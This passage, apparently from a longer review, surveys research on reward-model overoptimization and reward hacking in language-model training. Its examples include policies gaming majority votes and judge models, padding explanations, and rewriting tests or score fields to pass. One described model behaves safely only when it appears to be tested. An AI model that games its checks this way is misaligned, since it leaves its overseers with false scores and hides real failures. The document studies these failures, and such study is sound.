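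One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters rated "A sponge" highest, and that answer had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it rated one about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it rated one about potholes highest. That answer's gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is imperfect too. Results for single prompts are erratic, and a smooth pattern appears only in the average over many prompts.

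Gao and colleagues set the zero point for those averages at the starting policy's average score. A policy that has "lost its whole gain" is therefore back to the level of the starting model, which could already follow instructions reasonably well.

### The two curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the average gold score R:

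- best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a measures how much quality the policy gains as it moves away from its starting point, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Both curves rise and then fall, and each peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, twice the distance of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b × e^(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), so the peak comes at 1/e, or about 37%, of that distance.

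Calculating values on the best-of-n curve requires the KL divergence, which Gao and colleagues computed as ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses invented constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

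Best-of-n is a weak form of optimization. Past the peak, a developer in this example would have to sample another 24 million answers per prompt to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each step starts from where the last one ended. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.90 when the KL divergence is 20, falls to 0.55 at 81, and reaches zero at 148.

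The formulas also give the fraction of the peak gain that remains when optimization stops short of the peak or goes past it, whatever a and b are. At x times the best distance, that fraction is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning. At half the best distance, best-of-n keeps 75% of the gain and reinforcement learning keeps 85%. At 1.5 times the best distance, they keep 75% and 89%. At twice the best distance, which means four times the KL divergence, best-of-n has no gain left and reinforcement learning still has 61%. The reinforcement-learning curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer does not have to stop exactly there.

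### How much to trust the formulas

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking only at data up to n = 1,000, then sampled up to 60,000 answers and found that it still fit.

The reinforcement-learning formula is less well justified. It fails near the origin, where its slope becomes infinite, implying that the first tiny step of training yields infinite improvement per unit of distance. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this flaw, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant. The formula summarizes the data well over a certain range, but nobody derived it from an account of how training works.

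Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula for best-of-n gives only an upper limit on the true divergence. For a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula gives 4.0 at n = 147. The error is small when every possible answer is improbable and n is not too large, which is often the case for long written answers.

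Flawed proxies also don't always produce a hump. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under best-of-n, with some technical assumptions, the average true reward can follow only four patterns as n grows: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or a steady fall. They compare the common case, the rise and then fall, to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. In the previous section's signal-plus-noise model, however, overestimation alone never lowers true quality.

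### What moved the peak

Gao and colleagues next varied one factor at a time. Larger reward models did better, and both constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every reward model, with only b shrinking as the reward model grew. Small changes in b matter a good deal because b appears in an exponent. In the example above, cutting b by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18, moves the best stopping point from a KL divergence of 20 to 35 and raises the peak gain from 0.90 to 1.07.

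Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choice. Four passes over a dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a much better score.

More surprisingly, policy size had little effect on over-optimization. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. If finding exploits takes skill, as one side of the argument in the first section holds, the larger policy should have found the proxy's errors sooner and exploited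 them further.

This is weak evidence against the growing-together view, because it comes from only two policy sizes, both tiny by the standards of 2026, and from exploits that a policy finds by accident, such as writing at excessive length. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that the curves might stop holding once models could.

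Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty, which behaved like early stopping. A penalized policy settled at a smaller divergence, but its gold score was no higher than an unpenalized policy's at the same divergence. Its proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They cautioned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later reported consistent results with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. A quarter of the comparisons were deliberately mislabeled to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single reward model, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 was enough to prevent the decline, but the policy was significantly worse than it could have been, as one would expect if a strong penalty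 simply stops the policy before it reaches its peak.

Improving the reward worked better. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and gave each answer the lowest of the five scores. An answer is then overrated only if all five models overrate it. In reinforcement learning, this method still needed a penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance. In best-of-n sampling, it needed no penalty, and the researchers saw no decline in performance even with 12,500 answers per prompt.

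### The same shape without a reward model

Developers can also train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, trains the policy directly on pairs of answers. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model's probabilities as the baseline. One might expect this to eliminate overoptimization, since there is no separate reward model to exploit and the policy generates no new answers during training.

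Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tried DPO and two related methods, each with seven settings for how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's summary beat the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as the model's KL divergence from its starting point grew. In runs with loose constraints, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the data and then fell.

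Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about equally well. The hump is evidently robust, but its exact formula remains uncertain.

A policy can over-optimize a reward even when no separate reward model is trained. DPO treats the policy as its own reward model, and the implied reward for an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed that answer's probability. The training comparisons cover a tiny share of possible answers, so they barely constrain the implied reward for the rest. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that gives the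 first two answers equally often fits this data perfectly, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third, which nobody has rated. Training on pairs can therefore push probability toward unrated answers, and it did so in a small simulated environment.

In these experiments, unlike in Gao and colleagues', policy size made a clear difference. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimize almost at once, and the largest model over-optimized least. The two results are probably consistent, because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy but kept the reward model fixed, while in DPO the two are the same network. A larger policy in DPO therefore also has a better implied reward, and better reward models lead to less over-optimization in both sets of experiments. As one sign of this, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implied reward followed answer length much more closely in the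 weaker models than in the stronger ones. The weaker models may have learned little about what makes a good summary beyond its length.

Within any one model size, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy at picking the preferred summary was closely related to the quality of the policy's summaries, so neither was useful as a warning.

### How far it is safe to go

The curves imply that a safe distance exists, but a developer can't find it from the proxy score, which usually keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Finding the peak requires gold scores, which outside an experiment means collecting new human judgments. A rule for setting the distance in advance would be more convenient.

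Aouad and colleagues propose that the KL divergence K should grow in step with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Their ceiling on the gain, from the previous section, grows with the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. If K grows more slowly than log M, the developer leaves some of the value of the data unused. If it grows faster, the data can't guide the extra optimization, which begins to select for the proxy's errors.

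For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, so letting it increase by the same amount as ln M means that n can grow in proportion to M. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can sample about ten times as many answers, which adds 2.3 to the divergence. The rule does not give a starting value, because the ceiling also depends on how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to others, which nobody knows in advance.

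Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of their formula on a larger scale than Gao and colleagues had. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then let each proxy pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score it reached. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M.

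It is less certain that the change follows the square root of log M than that it is slow. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxy, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the researchers added noise to the labels. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, the square root fit better, and the difference was statistically significant.

Aouad and colleagues also tested only a fixed model, selecting among its answers or reweighting them to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, which is the case developers care about most. Their rule for the divergence budget therefore remains untested in policy training, where the KL divergence can reach the hundreds.

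A developer can also raise the limit by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes, so that the reward model learns to judge the answers the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that if k rounds of retraining each cover an equal part of the distance d, and a and b stay constant, the final gain rises by b × d × ln k. Because the logarithm grows more slowly as k increases, the first few rounds bring most of the benefit.

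Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried the procedure on a 410-million-parameter policy over four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. After one round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and it fell below the starting policy's score. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at large divergences. Improvement leveled off after about the third round, and a little overoptimization remained. These results agree with the general idea but do not test the formula, because the best ones came from resetting the policy to its original weights each round, so the distances did not add up as the formula assumes.

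### Does overoptimization make a model stupid?

The falling half of these curves shows a decline in performance on the intended task, as scored by a gold model or GPT-4 on prompts like those the policy trained on. The experiments neither show nor rule out a general loss of capability, because none of them tested an over-optimized policy broadly in other subjects or blocked the exploit to see what the policy could still do.

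With best-of-n, a decline in answer quality does not mean the model has become less capable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a comparison of ways to optimize against a flawed score, points out that the original model wrote every answer best-of-n returns. The weights are the same at n = 60,000 as at n = 1, so a developer who stops using the proxy still has the original model with all its abilities. The decline comes entirely from the proxy selecting worse answers from those the model wrote.

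Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so it could destroy ability. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n look similar when one plots the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. If it had been damaging the policy as well as exploiting the proxy, its gold score should have fallen sooner than that of best-of-n, which leaves the weights unchanged. The comparison covers only the range of proxy scores that both methods can reach, so it doesn't show what happens to a policy trained much further with reinforcement learning.

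Comparing large and small reward models also shows that distance from the original policy can't by itself cause the decline. At the same distance, a policy optimized against a large reward model loses less than one optimized against a small one. Beirami and colleagues give the usual reason for keeping the KL divergence small: a policy close to the original keeps most of its capabilities. But a policy can also keep its capabilities without staying close. Suppose a model learns to open every answer with a phrase that the original used once in a billion answers, and otherwise writes just as the original would have after that phrase. Its KL divergence is 20.7, slightly past the peak in the reinforcement-learning example above, but it may still know everything it knew before.

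The best evidence on the other side comes from Wolf and colleagues, who compared different starting points for each new round of training. Restarting from the original weights worked well, but continuing from the previous round's policy did not. Once such a policy had over-optimized twice, its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth round, even though the reward model had been learning from new comparisons. Starting partway between the original weights and the previous policy's weights helped on average but did not fix the worst cases. They concluded that over-optimized policies are hard to recover from.

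Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether lost ability can be recovered, and supporters of the self-limiting view can fairly cite it. How to interpret the result depends on what the policy had lost. Wolf and colleagues blame a fall in entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become less varied. A policy that answers in nearly the same way every time rarely produces a better answer for reinforcement learning to reinforce, even if its weights still contain the knowledge needed for one. Brief training on good demonstrations might have shown whether that knowledge remained, but the researchers continued only with reinforcement learning. The policy was also very small, and a developer who had kept a copy of the original weights would have lost only the time spent on training.

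## Training runs in which a flawed reward destroyed performance

Most of the models in the previous section got worse gradually and still gave recognizable answers to their prompts. Other runs have ended with a model that gives the same answer to every question or repeats itself until it reaches its output limit. These collapses are the best evidence that training on a flawed reward is self-limiting.

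### A model that grades itself by majority vote

For *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues trained a mathematics model without giving it any correct answers. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. A program found the most common final answer to each problem, then gave a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it and 0 to the rest.

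The vote works at first because correct solutions share the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. Suppose 12 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 reach ten different wrong answers, two each. The model is right only 37.5% of the time, but the vote picks the right answer, so training reinforces the 12 correct solutions. If a common mistake leads 14 solutions to the same wrong answer, the vote picks that answer and training reinforces the mistake.

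Shafayat and colleagues trained their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (an open model with 7 billion parameters), separately on three collections of problems and tested it on recent American competition problems that were in none of them. With each collection, its accuracy peaked at about double the starting model's. Training on MATH (12,000 problems) or past papers of the AIME competition (919 problems) brought it to the same peak as a control run that used the correct answers as its reward. Training on DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, brought it to a peak after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that the control run eventually reached. Its accuracy then collapsed while the control kept improving.

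After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every problem, which is wrong for nearly all of them. It also put stray words around the answer. One response consisted of "drained", a boxed 1, and the fragments "Zac" and "MemoryStream".

A model that always answers 1 gets a unanimous vote every time, so it earns the highest possible reward. The surrounding words don't affect the vote, so the reward did nothing to keep them coherent. Training included a KL penalty, but its coefficient was only 0.001, so a divergence of 100 results in a penalty of 0.1, much less than a unanimous vote can add.

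Switching to the template raises the reward most on hard problems. If the most common answer appears in 8 of 32 solutions, trying to solve the problem earns an average reward of 0.25, and switching to the template quadruples it. If 29 of 32 solutions already agree, the average is 0.91 and the template adds almost nothing. Consistent with this, when Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of DAPO, the reward soon leveled off at about 0.9 and the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. Its accuracy was comparable to that of the control trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. Training on the easier MATH problems did end in collapse, but only after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

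Two other remedies worked. In one, the starting model voted on every problem before training began, and those votes served as a fixed answer key. The template then earned a reward only when the answer in the key was 1. Training was stable and about as effective as the original method at its best. The other remedy was to stop training early, when performance peaked, which happened at nearly the same step on every test. A set of problems with known answers, 1% the size of DAPO, was enough to find that step.

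When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, again without answers, its solutions came to agree on nearly every problem, but it stayed accurate. They suspect that with so few problems, the model settles on a separate answer to each one before it finds a single answer it can give to all of them. Every solution then gets a reward of 1, so training stops changing the model.

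### Judges that reward the look of a correct answer

Asking a model whether an answer is correct can fail in much the same way as taking a vote, which measures only agreement. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve grade-school arithmetic problems and then judge its own solutions. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the model would reply "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close behind a run that used the true answers.

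Rentschler and Roberts then continued training well past that point. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The model filled its solutions with empty assurances that logic allowed no other answer, or repeated the final answer over and over. They compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever a question suggests.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judge models often accepted answers consisting only of an opener such as "Thought process:". A policy trained against such a judge collapsed into writing little besides these openers.

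Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the verdicts of four different judge models. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned to produce empty phrases that most of the judges accepted. Coste and colleagues' more successful ensemble used the lowest score instead of the average, so this result doesn't show that every kind of ensemble fails.

Giving the judge a few correct answers helped much more. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had the correct answer to 10% of the training problems, and fell only slightly when it had 1%. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few were enough. Suppose empty phrases raise the judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.95 to 0.99, which adds only 0.04 to the reward. If the judge has the correct answer and the solution is wrong, the probability might fall to 0.001, which lowers the reward by almost 7. Even if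 this happens on only one problem in a hundred, the average loss is about 0.07, more than the 0.04 gained from the phrases.

Training can also go wrong when the policy can see the correct answer. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the policy's prompt during training, then replaced it with a random one at test time. A policy rewarded for correct answers had learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained. A policy rewarded instead for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer mostly ignored the false hint and scored over 80%.

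### A teacher that favors repetition

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, giving each token a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability the teacher assigns to it. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, studied a run of this kind that went wrong, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student.

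After 100 rounds of training, 99.4% of the student's answers to competition problems hit the limit of 8,192 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher hit the limit in only 2.1% of its own answers, and none were severely repetitive. But it gave its best scores to the untrained student's longest and most repetitive answers, probably because repetition is easy to predict. A token to which the teacher gives a 50% probability scores −0.69, while the next word of a sentence that has already appeared five times might have a 99% probability and score −0.01.

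The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4% during this run, even though its behavior degenerated. It had almost no ability to lose at the start. With a different teacher and student, the same method raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% without severe repetition.

Cui and colleagues prevented the collapse without changing the teacher, by first training the student on good example solutions. This student rarely produced the repetitive answers that the teacher overrated, so later training had few of them to reinforce. It averaged 16.4% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 10.2% for the student that collapsed.

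### An exact score for every answer

In most of these experiments, researchers had to run separate tests to learn how far the reward had diverged from the true reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which a program could compute the true reward of every answer during training.

The task was to explain why an access gate had allowed or blocked an AI agent's request, such as sending an email. Each request had ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contained personal data. The model saw the gate's rules and its decision, and wrote a short explanation. Only 124,416 different requests were possible, so a program could go through them all and find every smallest set of features that settled a decision. Apart from small penalties, the true reward was

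F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

where P is the share of cited features that matter and R is the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites.

After training on example explanations, the policy, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.731 on 96 requests from gates it had not trained on. Two 150-step runs with the exact reward raised its score to 0.838 and 0.905, an average of 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the same starting model against flawed verifiers. One, the sufficiency verifier, checked whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the decision. Adding irrelevant features never undoes such a guarantee, so the easiest way to satisfy the verifier is to cite nearly everything. Late in training, the model wrote an explanation that cited eight features, only three of which mattered. Its P was 3/8 and its R was 1, for a true score of 0.55, but the verifier gave it a perfect 1.00.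 At the end of the run, the verifier's average score on the held-out requests was 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The explanations had not become longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the problem.

A verifier that checked only for the right decision word, "allowed" or "blocked", failed in a different way. The model already used the right word nearly every time, so almost every explanation scored 1. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight explanations in the batch had the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Its true score ended at 0.714. That score and the starting score each have a standard error of about 0.02, so the model may not have become any worse.

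### Unlearning and ceasing to learn

The table compares these runs with several others from the same experiment. Where there were two runs, it shows their average score. "Misranked pairs" is how often a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations in a separate check on specially written examples. Ties count as half.

| Verifier | Misranked pairs | Final true score | Change from start | Shortfall against exact reward | Steps with no signal (of 150) |
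|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.871 | +0.140 | none | 11 and 24 |
| Language-model judge | 9% | 0.865 | +0.134 | 0.006 | 26 |
| One gate rule missing | 7% | 0.857 | +0.126 | 0.014 | 16 and 4 |
| Decision word only | 45% | 0.714 | −0.017 | 0.157 | 137 |
| R only | 19% | 0.692 | −0.039 | 0.179 | 75 |
| Random errors (15% per feature) | 19% | 0.663 | −0.068 | 0.208 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 21% | 0.653 | −0.078 | 0.218 | 68 and 51 |

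Compared with the exact reward, the decision-word verifier looks almost as harmful as the one that rewards R alone, but nearly all of its shortfall is missed improvement. Even in the sufficiency runs, missed improvement accounts for about two thirds of the shortfall (0.140 of 0.218). The remaining 0.078 is a real decline, though it may reflect a habit of padding rather than a lost ability to tell which features matter.

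A run with little training signal can still lose performance. In a second implementation of the experiment, one decision-word run ended 0.094 below its exact-reward control, about as far below as the sufficiency run did. The occasional updates it still received depended only on the decision word and the length of the explanation, so they could change the model's reasons without regard to their quality.

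Not every flawed verifier did harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one of the gate's rules from the verifier, the verifier scored the explanations far too low but still ranked them nearly correctly, and the model learned almost as much as with the exact reward. The language-model judge also ranked them well, although only one run tested it. The theory of pass-or-fail verifiers predicts that a verifier that is right more often than wrong will only slow learning, but random errors did more damage than that. The sufficiency verifier did slightly more damage than the random one with about 60% as many updates. Unlike random errors, it pushed the model in a consistent direction, toward padding.

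In ten further runs with the second implementation, the model trained with the sufficiency verifier always scored below its control, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, and the difference was statistically clear in seven runs. For Phi-3.5-mini, a different model, the shortfall grew from 0.017 to 0.087 when better preparation raised its baseline from 0.672 to 0.764. The more capable version lost more performance, which fits the view that skill and exploitation grow together. But better preparation did not increase the damage to Qwen3-4B.

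### When the training procedure shares the blame

Training can also break down for reasons unrelated to the reward. In their first attempts, Arunkumar and colleagues used a higher learning rate, smaller batches and no limit on the size of each update. One run with the exact reward then fell to a true score of 0.401. A run with random errors in the reward fell to 0.083, compared with 0.678 under the later, gentler settings. They measured the two collapsed runs on only eight requests each, but the differences are too large to be measurement noise. Aggressive settings can evidently make a modest flaw in the reward much more damaging.

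The same question applies to a longer run that Verma (2026) describes in detail in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The model was an agent that answered questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured how well the answer matched the correct one, and another measured whether the retrieved text supported the answer. The other three penalized too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

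The reward added separate scores together, so an agent could earn points for good conduct while giving a wrong answer. At step 500, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the correct ones. By step 1,000, the training reward had climbed to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The agent was making only about one search per question, and its score for supported answers was about 88%. At step 1,302, the run broke down, and the agent's outputs grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run broke down again at step 1,416.

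The fix was to multiply the four conduct terms by a "gate" that depends on correctness. If c is the correctness score, from 0 to 1, the gate is c/(1 + e^(−c)), which is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. If good conduct is worth 0.4, a well-behaved wrong answer earns 0.4 when the terms are simply added. With the gate, it earns nothing, while a well-behaved right answer earns 1.29. Verma reports that this stopped the reward hacking, but warns that on very hard tasks the gate would almost always be at or near 0, leaving the agent with hardly any signal about its conduct.

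Verma's later comparisons make it less clear what caused the final breakdown. A run with the summed reward and no gate got worse but did not collapse. A run rewarded only for correctness, with no conduct terms to exploit, collapsed around step 600 and made far too many searches. The falling accuracy at step 1,000 is therefore good evidence of a flawed reward, but unstable training may have contributed as much as the reward to the breakdown 300 steps later.

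### What the collapses have in common

All the models with published sizes were small by current standards, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and each trained on a narrow kind of task. Several of the collapses came only after long training, well past the peak in accuracy, but the distillation run collapsed after just 100 rounds and the padding run after 150 steps.

More importantly, the exploits took almost no skill. Even a weak model can answer "1", repeat a sentence, cite every feature or announce that an answer is correct. Some of these behaviors were present before training. In the distillation experiment, for example, about 4% of the untrained student's answers were severely repetitive. When such an easy exploit earns at least as much reward as good work, a policy can raise its reward without becoming more capable. These runs therefore provide little evidence about exploits that require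 planning or a close reading of the test code. Models have also trained on exploitable rewards without collapsing.

A collapse also leaves the final model useless, but a developer may still be able to keep an earlier version. Shafayat and colleagues' model doubled its accuracy before it broke down, and a developer who tested it on a small set of correct answers could have stopped in time to keep most of that gain. Without those answers, the developer would have seen the reward keep rising, although in that run a sudden jump in KL divergence also signaled the collapse.

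### Whether the lost ability could come back

These experiments show severe losses on the intended task. None of them tested a collapsed model broadly on unrelated subjects or retrained one with a corrected reward, so they provide almost no measure of general competence or of how much lost ability could be recovered.

Training a model on its own majority vote doesn't seem to reduce its general competence before a collapse. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, included this method among those they compared on three small models. They warned that a model could satisfy the vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem, but theirs had not done so. After training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score rose from 63.6% to 67.8% on a mathematics test, from 41.7% to 43.2% on MMLU-Pro (an exam covering many subjects), and from 73.6% to 75.5% on a test of common sense. The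 other two models also kept or slightly improved their scores on these tests.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested their padding model on real access policies from public software, which had features absent from its training data. The model still cited nearly everything and scored 0.779 on average, compared with 0.728 for the original Qwen3-4B. The difference was within the margin of error, and citing everything happens to score well on these policies. The test shows that the padding carried over to new policies, but the task was too similar to the training task to measure general competence.

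Like Wolf and colleagues' over-optimized policies, a model that always answers 1 would be hard to fix with reinforcement learning alone, even if its mathematical knowledge were intact. Retraining it on a few worked solutions would better test how much of that knowledge remained.

The closest thing to a recovery came in a distillation run in which Cui and colleagues ignored every answer that reached the length limit, so that training could not reinforce those answers. The student at first followed much the same path as the one that collapsed, but its answers then became shorter and less repetitive again. It ended with an average of 13.2% on the four sets of competition problems, 3 points more than the collapsed student, even though it had learned from only about a tenth of its answers. The run shows that a student can recover when it is close to collapse, but because the filter was in place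 from the start, it does not show whether a student can recover after training has fully reinforced the collapse.

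## Training runs in which skill survived or grew alongside cheating

The models in the previous section that collapsed had found exploits that take almost no skill. Researchers first studied harder exploits systematically in small agents that learned a single task from scratch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used four simulated environments: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and trained agents on each, varying the network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

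### Larger agents and flawed rewards

Larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward, but under five of the nine rewards they earned less true reward. In four of those five cases the drop was sudden. Agents behaved acceptably up to a certain size, beyond which they used a different strategy.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favored short commutes, but the proxy favored a high average speed. Smaller agents merged the cars, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger agents kept the cars stopped on the ramp. For example, if 20 cars are on the highway at 30 meters per second, and one car merges at 25 and slows the others to 28, the average speed is 27.9. If that car stays stopped on the ramp and the others continue at 30, the average is 28.6. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the car on the ramp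 never finishes its commute.

Making agents more capable in other ways had similar effects. Finer control over acceleration left the traffic agents' proxy reward roughly unchanged but lowered their true reward. In a version of Riverraid that penalized jerky movement too lightly, longer training at first raised both rewards but later lowered the true reward.

A lower true reward doesn't always mean less skillful work. In the insulin simulation, the proxy measured the patient's medical risk and the true reward measured the cost of treatment. Larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which raised the overall cost. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. An extra 10 units a day would cost $1,168 a year, so they would pay for themselves only if they prevented nearly one emergency visit a year.

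In another version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting little, and the true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger agents generally steered better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose with agent size. A few agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

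Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy exploited a fixed reward model no faster than a smaller one, which seems to conflict with these results. But their policies drifted into their exploits, while stopping on the ramp is a distinct strategy that an agent has to discover. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a smaller, trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

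The experiments support the view that ability helps an agent exploit its reward, but they can't show whether exploitation damages other abilities, because the agents had no others.

### Four games with loopholes

Language models have other abilities they could lose. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes language models trained on four games, each with a different loophole. In the first, a model could earn its reward by behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests. In the second, it could overstate how likely its answers were to be correct. In the third, it could raise an automatic measure of quality by copying text, and in the fourth, it could edit the field containing the score.

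The models often learned to use loopholes without being told to look for them. In some cases, they took these shortcuts more often while their ordinary task scores stayed the same or improved, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen nothing wrong. The shortcuts carried over to other settings in limited ways, and they also spread from a capable model to other models trained on its outputs. In several cases, shortcuts persisted longer in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had learned them from another model's examples.

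A steady task score is most informative when the exploit can't affect it. A model that calls every answer correct may still answer as well as before, and its accuracy will show whether it does. An automatic measure that rewards copying is less useful because the exploit can raise the score.

### An arithmetic puzzle with an editable test

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) designed a task on which a program can count honest solutions exactly. The model receives a few numbers and a target, and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The puzzle and the test are in separate files, and the model can edit both. Apart from a small part for correct formatting, the reward depends on whether the test passes, so the model can earn it by rewriting the test to approve everything. A separate check against the original puzzle gave the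 true reward, which was not used in training.

The researchers first trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, directly on this reward. Only two learned to cheat, while the other six became better at the puzzles even though the loophole was open throughout. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up cheating about 60% of the time, always by changing the target to a number it could reach.

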